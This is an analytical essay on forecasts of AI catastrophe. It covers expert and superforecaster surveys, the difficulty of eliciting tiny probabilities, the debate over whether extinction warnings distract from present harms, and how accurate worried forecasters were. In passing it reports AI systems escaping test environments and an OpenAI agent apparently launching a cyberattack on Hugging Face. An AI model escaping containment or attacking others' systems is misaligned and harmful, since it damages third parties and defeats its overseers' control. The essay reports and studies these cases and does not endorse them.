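A consistent forecaster can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. Their estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. In one of the institute's examples, a concerned person who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% sees a 20% chance of some reassuring development by 2030. If it happens, their estimate will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The weighted average is 25%. Even a very informative question can leave two people far apart if each expects the answer that suits their present view.

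The researchers also couldn't say how participants' forecasts would change if they learned several answers at once. AI that can evade shutdown is probably also good at writing and deploying other AI, so adding up the changes from each question would count some of the evidence twice.

The better-supported explanations were about the long run and people's general view of the world. Nearly everyone expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would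 respond to the danger.

The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery. The concerned group gave 40%. Much of the difference between the two groups' forecasts for 2100 is therefore about when AI might go wrong, even though the sceptics' forecasts look like confidence that it will turn out well.

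The two groups disagreed because they started from different reference classes, which led to very different priors. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems, whereas the concerned group was more willing to rely on theory.

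Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't often end in conversions either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars usually had a joint experiment to argue about, but nobody could run an experiment on the year 2100.

### The panel of 2026

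The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from 19 May to 10 June. Panellists gave the probability of an AI-related catastrophe, again one that kills more than 10% of people within five years, under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

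| Median expert: AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To use these numbers, you have to decide how likely rapid progress is. If you give it a 25% chance and treat every other case as slow, the figure for 2100 is 4%. At 75%, it is 8%. There is also a moderate scenario, which would fall somewhere between.

The scenario labels may be misleading. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…*, a post from November 2025, objects that even the slow scenario is very ambitious and describes something close to human-level AI. The post may overstate this, since the institute describes the AI in that scenario as an assistant to human workers. But a reader shouldn't take the 2% as an estimate for a world in which AI stops improving.

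The panel thought a smaller disaster was much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. A person can consistently give this a 70% chance and a catastrophe a 2% chance, because a catastrophe would have to kill a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 million people. Some panellists thought that a smaller disaster would make a catastrophe less likely by prompting governments to act.

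The panel's latest timelines come from a survey a few weeks earlier, which the institute published as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey counts artificial general intelligence as having arrived when most of the panel agrees that a commercial system can beat a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047 on the same assumption. Allowing for the 20% chance that the technology doesn't arrive this century, the experts' probability of arrival by 2050 is closer to 40% than to 50%.

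Even those dates may be too late. The same survey asked respondents to predict the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This result is a reason to give the rapid scenario some extra weight, though one benchmark can't refute a forecast for 2050.

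Medians also hide a lot of disagreement, so "experts say 10%" gives only the middle of a wide range. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts across the panel's questions to differences between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

### Why very small probabilities are hard to elicit

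Most research on forecasting accuracy uses questions whose true probability is between 20% and 80%. People have little practice estimating probabilities below 1%, and they get almost no feedback on those estimates. If AI hasn't wiped us out by 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03.

The wording of a question can affect people's estimates more than their knowledge of the subject does. The institute recruited several hundred members of the public online and asked them to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The typical answer was 5%, with 2% for extinction by AI. Both figures fell between those of the experts and the superforecasters. The institute then showed the same people eight or ten rare events with their odds, and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and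 to 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI. The new AI estimate was 600,000 times lower than the first.

Nobody had learned anything new about AI. Some people probably say "2%" to mean "hardly ever" because they have no feel for the difference between one in fifty and one in a million. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer she had to be an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

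But the lower answers aren't obviously better. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people picked the lowest number that remained. They seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything you've got", which isn't an estimate of probability.

Examples can correct a guess as well as distort it. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. He told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and she revised her answer to 1 in 70,000. The right answer is about 1 in 50,000. The comparison helped because lightning and wasps are similar dangers, and she could reason about which kills more people. Forecasters have no similar danger with a known death rate to compare with extinction by AI.

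When Karger gave the interview, the institute hadn't tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Commenting on the tournament announcement, one of its staff expected a smaller effect on them, because experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still make a huge difference. Until someone runs the test, it makes sense to treat precise values below 1% as rough, and to rely more on the estimates of catastrophe, which are larger and less affected by the problem. Researchers can at least test different ways of asking on rare events with known rates, such as deaths from falling fridges, and then use the most accurate method.

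A single percentage can also hide how little someone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You know that one side has a star and that three others might have one. Your confidence that a star will come up, based on what you know for certain, is one in six, but its plausibility is as high as four in six. CSET argues that AI risk is similar, since most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance, and recommends reporting both numbers. A wide range is more honest than "42%", though anyone who has to place a bet will still need a figure from within it. The range is most useful for showing how much it would help to learn more.

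### Whether low estimates reflect knowledge or habit

Superforecasters might give low probabilities because they recognize that an argument for catastrophe is bad, or because they have learned to predict that nothing dramatic will happen. That habit serves them well in the contests where they earned the name, where most questions were about events less than two years away, but it can fail over longer periods. Someone who predicts every year that there will be no upheaval may be right 99 times in 100, but at that rate an upheaval within 70 years is more likely than not.

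Some evidence suggests that the forecasts were based on knowledge. Where good historical data existed, the two groups in the tournament mostly agreed. Both put the chance that asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes end humanity by 2100 at about 0.004%, and both gave similar forecasts of global warming. So the superforecasters weren't dismissing every disaster and the experts weren't exaggerating every one. In 2026, superforecasters thought a deadly or very costly AI accident was more likely than the experts did and expected human-level AI slightly sooner, which would be surprising if they simply refused to take AI seriously. The sceptics in the collaboration could also name a finding that would lead them to raise their estimate tenfold.

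Other evidence suggests that forecasters on both sides answer partly from habit. People in the tournament who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. These risks have different causes, so the pattern suggests that a general sense of how fragile the world is influences all the answers. That sense could lead worried forecasters to estimate too high or calm ones to estimate too low. Lack of familiarity may also play a part, as Field suggested about AI researchers. McCluskey's account of superforecasters who assumed the progress was hype is consistent with that suggestion.

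The better people were at reciprocal scoring, the lower their estimates of risk. The median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of five people. Nobody has shown that skill at predicting other people's opinions carries over to predicting the distant future. If it does, this pattern is a strong argument for the lower figures. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored well because they were good at predicting one another. They are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts together.

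Nor did the organisers draw either group at random. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has worried about AI for years. Some of the most alarmed experts may have been too busy to take part, while three superforecasters told Karger that they were staying out because they thought the risks weren't real. A commenter on the announcement adds that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. These biases push in different directions, and nobody knows their size. The short-range questions that have since come due don't settle the matter, because accuracy on them had no clear link with beliefs about long-run risk, as the institute found in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

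Before the tournament, Alexander gave extinction by AI a 33% chance. The medians of the tournament's two groups of forecasters were 3% and 0.38%. He could think of no good excuse for dismissing people with better records than his own, but McCluskey's report of the arguments they had used made him less impressed by their conclusion. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%. That is a modest change given the size of the gap, and someone without strong views of their own would have less reason to stay so far from the forecasters.

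Karger warns against assuming that the truth must lie between the two groups' forecasts, since both could be too high or both too low. He suggests testing a decision with each group's number to see whether it changes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* does this for research funding, and the answer depends heavily on whose forecasts are used. With AI, the choice of forecast may matter less than the dispute suggests. One sceptic in the collaboration wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the various threats to humanity, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI.

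## Whether fear of catastrophe draws attention from present harms

Someone can accept that AI might cause a catastrophe and still object to warnings about it. AI systems already discriminate, spread falsehoods and put people out of work. Legislatures pass few laws in a year, and people tend to worry about whatever those around them are worrying about. If warnings of extinction take attention that present harms would have received, the warnings do damage now, whether or not a catastrophe ever comes. Cegłowski's complaint about neglected everyday problems is a broader version of this distraction argument.

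Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of extinction suits tech executives whether or not they are sincere, because it lets them avoid addressing the harms that people already know about. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX joined calls to slow AI development, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

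Delaying action on present harms may hurt most the people who have the least say in the decision. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe this worry as "deferred justice", in which marginalised groups have to wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative danger. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the worry to poorer countries, citing Kenya, which had misinformation wars before today's chatbots existed.

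Critics who call the fear a distraction may mean that it makes the public care less about present harms, that it diverts money and legislation from them, or that belief in a grand goal makes AI developers careless about the damage they do while pursuing it. Any of these could be true without the others.

### What the public worries about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the best test of the claim about public concern, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They conducted three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT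 rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style the same across topics.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how much they would matter. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, they should also have lowered the ratings of present harms.

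| Effect of catastrophe headlines on ratings of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, only the rise of 0.18 remained statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the distraction argument, narrowly missed significance. They then repeated the question with 4,800 people, each of whom rated every outcome instead of one chosen at random, and the fall didn't recur. The third experiment's results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible. The experiment also doesn't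 establish that warnings of extinction make people more worried about present harms, as some people have concluded from it.

Reading a few headlines on one day is also very different from following the news for years. The participants answered soon after reading, and they didn't have to choose between risks. They could rate both bias and extinction at 9 out of 10, whereas someone with time for one campaign meeting this month has to pick a subject. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and asked people to sign a petition in the earlier experiments, but they used the ratings to test the distraction argument. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes, with suitable caution, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

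Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. The search figures that Trippenbach and colleagues reported suggest that the public has been curious about much more than extinction. Lennard's own example is also a problem for this version of the argument, because opposition to data centres and classroom AI grew while prominent people kept warning about extinction.

Experts' worries are also spread widely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025–2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (27%), concentration of power (24%) and disinformation (22%). Even the top choice got only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if the choices had been spread evenly. However, the five-year limit probably favoured harms that have already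 begun.

### Money, research and laws

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes what the public cares about from what officials and donors attend to. It sets the result of the headline experiments beside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible. The result and the argument could both be right, because the public can keep caring about biased algorithms while officials and donors turn to something else.

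Erich Grunewald checked what happened to attention, money and policy after warnings of extinction became front-page news in the spring of 2023. He works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics. He looked first at President Biden's executive order on AI, which came out that October and still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". But at the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November, three of the four round tables on risk were about subjects related to extinction. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of distraction, though he thought an international meeting had good reason to concentrate on global dangers.

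He also examined Google searches from January 2022 on. After allowing for general interest in AI, he estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk lowered interest in copyright by 0.3 standard deviations and raised interest in the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. He couldn't distinguish most of the other effects from zero. These estimates assume that nothing else drives both kinds of search, an assumption Grunewald himself didn't believe. They also implied that interest in existential risk slightly reduced interest in Paul Christiano, who has spent his career on that risk, so the smaller effects may well be noise.

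Critics who focus on present harms gained Twitter followers faster during the alarming headlines than before them. They also kept raising money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. But foundations can take many months to change what they fund, and Grunewald wrote within a year of the headlines.

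A more serious weakness is that interest in everything to do with AI grew after ChatGPT's release. Present harms could have gained money and attention, but less than they would have without the talk of extinction. Changes over time therefore can't show whether that talk was a distraction.

Shares of the total can mislead too. Suppose a regulator has 50 staff, all of whom work on present harms. If a scare about extinction moves 10 of them to other work, present harms lose a fifth of their staff. But if the scare persuades parliament to pay for a total of 80 staff, of whom 20 work on extinction, present harms gain 10 staff even though their share falls from 100% to 75%.

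Newer figures on charitable funding show a large gap. Ten American foundations pledged $500 million over five years to address AI's effects on work, education, democracy, culture and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute among the first grantees. Each received $500,000, and Grunewald had tracked both.

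That pledge averages $100 million a year. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026. The bulletin's 2026 estimates for all the funders it lists add up to roughly $1.85 billion, with some double counting. The pledge isn't fully comparable with these estimates, because the ten foundations also make grants outside it and some AI safety money goes to present problems, such as cyberattacks.

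A gap in funding does not show that money was diverted, however. If donors who used to pay for work on discrimination had switched to work on extinction risk, that would be strong evidence of distraction. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* found little sign that donors had switched in this way. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been giving to AI safety for a long time. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who support about a dozen causes. If they gave less to AI safety, their other causes would be the most likely to benefit.

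One of those causes is malaria, which makes Cegłowski's broader complaint more plausible than the narrower one about AI's present harms, because a donor can't give the same dollar to both AI safety and mosquito nets. Even for malaria, the evidence is mixed. Manifund reports that the Against Malaria Foundation received its largest grant ever from Coefficient in August 2026, the same year Coefficient more than doubled its spending on AI safety.

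Future donations could provide a clearer case of distraction than anything in the figures so far. The Next Web reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in assets for charity. Paying out a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion, far more than anyone now spends on either kind of AI risk. Much of that wealth depends on the value of AI companies, so the donors might prefer to fund research on distant dangers over campaigns against their own data centres, though nobody has shown that they will.

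Fear of catastrophe could also divert research from present harms if work on both drew on a fixed supply of people. Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 6,442 papers on AI safety, AI ethics or both. "Safety" here covers existential risk and the control of powerful systems, and "ethics" covers bias and other present harms. Of these papers, 2,874 were purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, which shows that the two communities seldom work together but not that either takes researchers from the other.

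The near-equality is partly due to Roytburg and Miller's choice of sources. They included two specialist conferences on ethics and one on security, and left out papers that had not appeared at a conference. The division looks less stark when one counts people instead of collaborations, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

The evidence from legislation is the hardest to interpret. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds most of them unsupported. One step is that fear of extinction leads politicians to legislate about future AI instead of present AI. The paper replies that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. But legislators had already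 worked on the vetoed bill and passed it, and the veto doesn't show how much of their time it took. Readers may also want to bear in mind that Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks.

Roytburg and Miller say that major international reports on AI safety have concentrated on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected bias, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics do the reverse. But when politicians neglect present harms, fear of extinction is only one possible reason. Amodei writes that AI opportunity, not AI risk, was driving many political decisions by 2025–2026. A government that wants data centres built quickly has reason to ignore both complaints about their water use and warnings about extinction.

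The evidence therefore suggests that fear of AI catastrophe has not drawn much money away from present harms. It may still have had a smaller effect on laws and official agendas, and some future funding seems worth watching.

### Whether one worry brings others with it

The usual reply to the distraction argument is that people who worry about one harm from AI tend to worry about others. To someone who believes that companies release systems they don't understand, both a biased hiring tool and an uncontrollable superintelligence seem more likely. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, asks why we can't care about both, and argues that sensible regulation has to deal with both. He accepts that time and money are limited, but thinks this is a reason to plan for the two together.

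Some measures help with both present harms and catastrophic risks. Tools that reveal how a model reaches its answers can expose a bias or a hidden goal. Rules requiring companies to report accidents are useful whether the accident is a false arrest or a model's escape from a test environment. Present harms might also make a catastrophe more likely, as *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues. For instance, a country whose citizens no longer agree on basic facts would probably handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis worse.

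Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, used to argue that fear of catastrophe distracts from present harms, but has since said he was wrong. He thinks safety and ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work since the 2023 executive order, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. His opinion carries some extra weight because he gave up an argument that favored his own side, but he is describing what he has seen and hasn't measured it.

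The reply has limits. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some measures compete. Removing prejudice from training data, for example, may do nothing to stop a powerful system from escaping control, and an engineer who spends the week on one can't spend it on the other. People can also become more worried about both bias and extinction without doing more about both. They may still give all their spare money to preventing extinction.

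### Whether a grand goal makes developers careless

Newport makes a different accusation in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that belief in superintelligence directly causes present harm. He thinks nobody knows how to build such an AI, or whether it is possible. But he argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on building it first will care less about the damage they cause along the way. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent launched a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face without OpenAI realising at first, as Hawkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Launched An 'Unprecedented' Hack On Rival AI System*. Newport blames negligent experiments, which he says OpenAI ran to make rapid progress on a hacking test it saw as a milestone towards superintelligence. He compares the experiments to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars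 onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

The mechanism is believable. If you think a good outcome for everyone who will ever live depends on your finishing first, a few hacked computers will seem a minor harm. But Newport bases his account of what drove the experiments on conversations with unnamed people connected to the companies. He admits that OpenAI may have wanted a good result on the test to impress investors before a share sale.

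Ordinary pressure to keep to a schedule can produce the same carelessness, without anyone believing that humanity's future is at stake. Price recounts how engineers warned in 1986 that it was too cold to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, because the seals in its booster rockets might fail. One NASA manager asked whether they expected him to wait until April. The engineers' own managers then overruled them, and seven astronauts died.

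Competition could also explain the AI experiments without any belief in superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's warning was about a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Two companies selling similar products would have reason to race even if both expected AI to remain an ordinary technology. Suppose a company would run such an experiment 50% of the time under commercial pressure alone, and 60% of the time if it also believed in superintelligence. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.2, so the experiment is very weak evidence about whether the belief mattered.

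Belief and competition can also reinforce each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. A company may race because its staff think a rival would handle superintelligence less responsibly, and investors may fund the race because they expect a profit. A commenter on Newport's essay objects that systems from Meta and the Chinese lab Moonshot have also escaped from test environments, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI and Anthropic. This would weaken Newport's explanation if Meta and Moonshot didn't share the belief, but Meta has also said that it is pursuing superintelligence. Internal records of who approved an experiment and why would be better evidence, as would a comparison with companies that compete just as hard but aren't pursuing superintelligence.

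Newport's argument also applies only to those who fear AI and believe the right people must build superintelligence first, since that belief might excuse recklessness. Coxon feared a catastrophe and resigned, while Yudkowsky and Soares fear one and want a ban. Someone who thinks a technology could kill everyone, and that nobody should build it yet, has no reason to accept damage for the sake of speed.

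Newport's explanation is therefore plausible as one cause of the experiments, but he hasn't shown that it was the main one. He wants the companies to follow ordinary safety procedures for research, and a well-sealed test environment would protect other people's computers whether its builders wanted to create superintelligence or raise their share price. The case for such procedures is even stronger if Newport is wrong and superintelligence is possible.

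## Whether people with grand views of AI forecast the near term worse

Cegłowski and other critics suspect that belief in AI catastrophe makes people bad judges of what is coming. If so, believers should have done worse than others on forecasts whose outcomes are now known. The best reason to expect this is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts with one big idea forecast worse than experts who drew on many.

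### Hedgehogs and foxes

In the 1980s Tetlock watched political advisers on the left and the right explain away their failure to foresee what happened in the Soviet Union, and decided to track how accurate experts' forecasts were. Tetlock recounted in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007) that 284 experts went on to make about 28,000 forecasts. The experts were overconfident. Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time.

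Education, experience and access to classified information made no clear difference to accuracy, but style of thinking did. Tetlock took his labels from the Greek poet Archilochus, who wrote that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog one big thing. Hedgehogs applied a single theory, such as Marxism or libertarianism, to everything and trusted it. Foxes borrowed from several theories and were readier to admit mistakes. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives scores from Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, on a scale where the average expert gets zero and higher is better:

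| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Base rates from the recent past | −0.045 to −0.025 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Simple extrapolation of each case's own trend | 0.025 to 0.035 |
| The best statistical models | 0.07 |

Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, and worse in their own field than outside it. The hedgehogs with the most extreme politics had the lowest scores. But foxes trailed the best models by more than they beat the hedgehogs, so the study gives little reason to defer to foxes either. Recent base rates also did badly when nobody adjusted them for the case.

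Foxes did better partly because they changed their minds more. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that when a result surprised them, foxes moved their estimates 59% as far as Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs 19%. If the rule required raising an estimate from 20% to 60%, a typical fox would have raised it to about 44% and a typical hedgehog to about 28%.

Hedgehogs sometimes foresee what nobody else does. Tetlock credits them with predicting the civil war in Yugoslavia and the collapse of the internet bubble, but they also predicted a global depression and nuclear attacks by developing countries. One spectacular success is therefore a poor reason to trust a forecaster if you don't know how many other spectacular things they predicted.

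### Why a grand view needn't make someone a hedgehog

Tetlock's finding is about how people reason, not how grand their beliefs are. One person may expect AI catastrophe because a single theory of intelligence seems to settle the matter, while another reaches the same forecast by averaging surveys, trends and past cases. Sceptics can be hedgehogs too, for instance if they explain every piece of AI news as part of a financial bubble. Tetlock mentions both "doomster" hedgehogs, who think we are on the edge of apocalypse, and "boomster" ones.

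In his data, forecasters' beliefs mattered much less to their accuracy than their style of thinking. In the 2007 talk, he said that optimists did no better or worse than pessimists. Overcoming Bias describes a weak effect in the book, with moderates doing somewhat better than people at either extreme.

Later work also makes the distinction between foxes and hedgehogs look less useful for identifying good forecasters. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied 743 people who forecast world events over two years in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Whether participants rated themselves as more like a fox or a hedgehog didn't predict their accuracy. Open-mindedness did, but with a correlation of only 0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. Political knowledge and reasoning ability had correlations of about 0.22,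 and working in a team had a correlation of 0.30.

This doesn't refute the earlier study. Tetlock, who also co-authored the new one, based the earlier study on much more than a single question, and hedgehogs may not recognize themselves as hedgehogs. The forecasting questions also differed. Those in the new study stayed open for 109 days on average, and a grand theory may harm a forecast about next month less than one about the next five years.

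Tetlock's work is a reason to be wary of anyone who explains everything with one idea, but it can't show whether people who fear AI forecast badly. Judging that requires looking at their forecasts about AI.

### The tournament's first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is the most direct test so far, because it asked the same people about human extinction and about events due within three years. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 separately scored questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on four AI results that came true:

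| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

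Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters, who were much less worried about extinction, underestimated it more. The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depended largely on how fast language models improved, so the combined evidence for the experts is far weaker than the ratio of about 65 you get by multiplying the four ratios. The fair figure is perhaps not much above the ratio for one result.

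The experts were not good at this either. On the olympiad question, a forecast of 8.6% gets a Brier score of 0.84 and a forecast of 2.3% gets 0.95, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

Expecting rapid change didn't make forecasts more accurate for every technology. Superforecasters thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts thought $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but were closer only on AI. Their optimism about technology in general may explain part of their success with AI.

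The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* calls this "overall performance parity". The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, so accuracy on these questions did depend on skill or effort.

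Individual participants still failed to beat two very simple forecasts, one that nothing would change and one that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but not that it beat the trend forecast.

The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. It would have failed on the four AI results.

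Short-range accuracy had no clear relationship with beliefs about extinction, which is the most important result for the grandiosity charge. The institute sorted participants into four groups by their short-range accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. If fear of catastrophe came from generally bad judgement, the more frightened participants should have done worse, but they did about as well as the others. Equally, the worried can't cite their short-range record as a reason to believe their long-range forecasts.

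The test is limited because 38 questions may be too few to detect a modest relationship. Short-range skill may also matter more for long-range forecasts than the test suggests. According to LeCompte, the better short-range forecasters in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* study also did better on longer-range questions, although those covered years rather than most of a century.

More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including whether Bostrom will by then agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he agrees, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

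Many forecasters have already moved in the experts' direction. Both experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

### A survey of worried forecasters

The tournament included worried and unworried people. A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, mostly attracted the worried. Around the start of 2025, it asked 421 people to forecast AI's progress over the year. According to Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results, three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Half expected such AI by 2030. These are people whom critics would call grandiose, and this is how their median forecasts did:

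| Question | Starting value | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
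| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks and overestimated AI's score on only one. Their Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Some had assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

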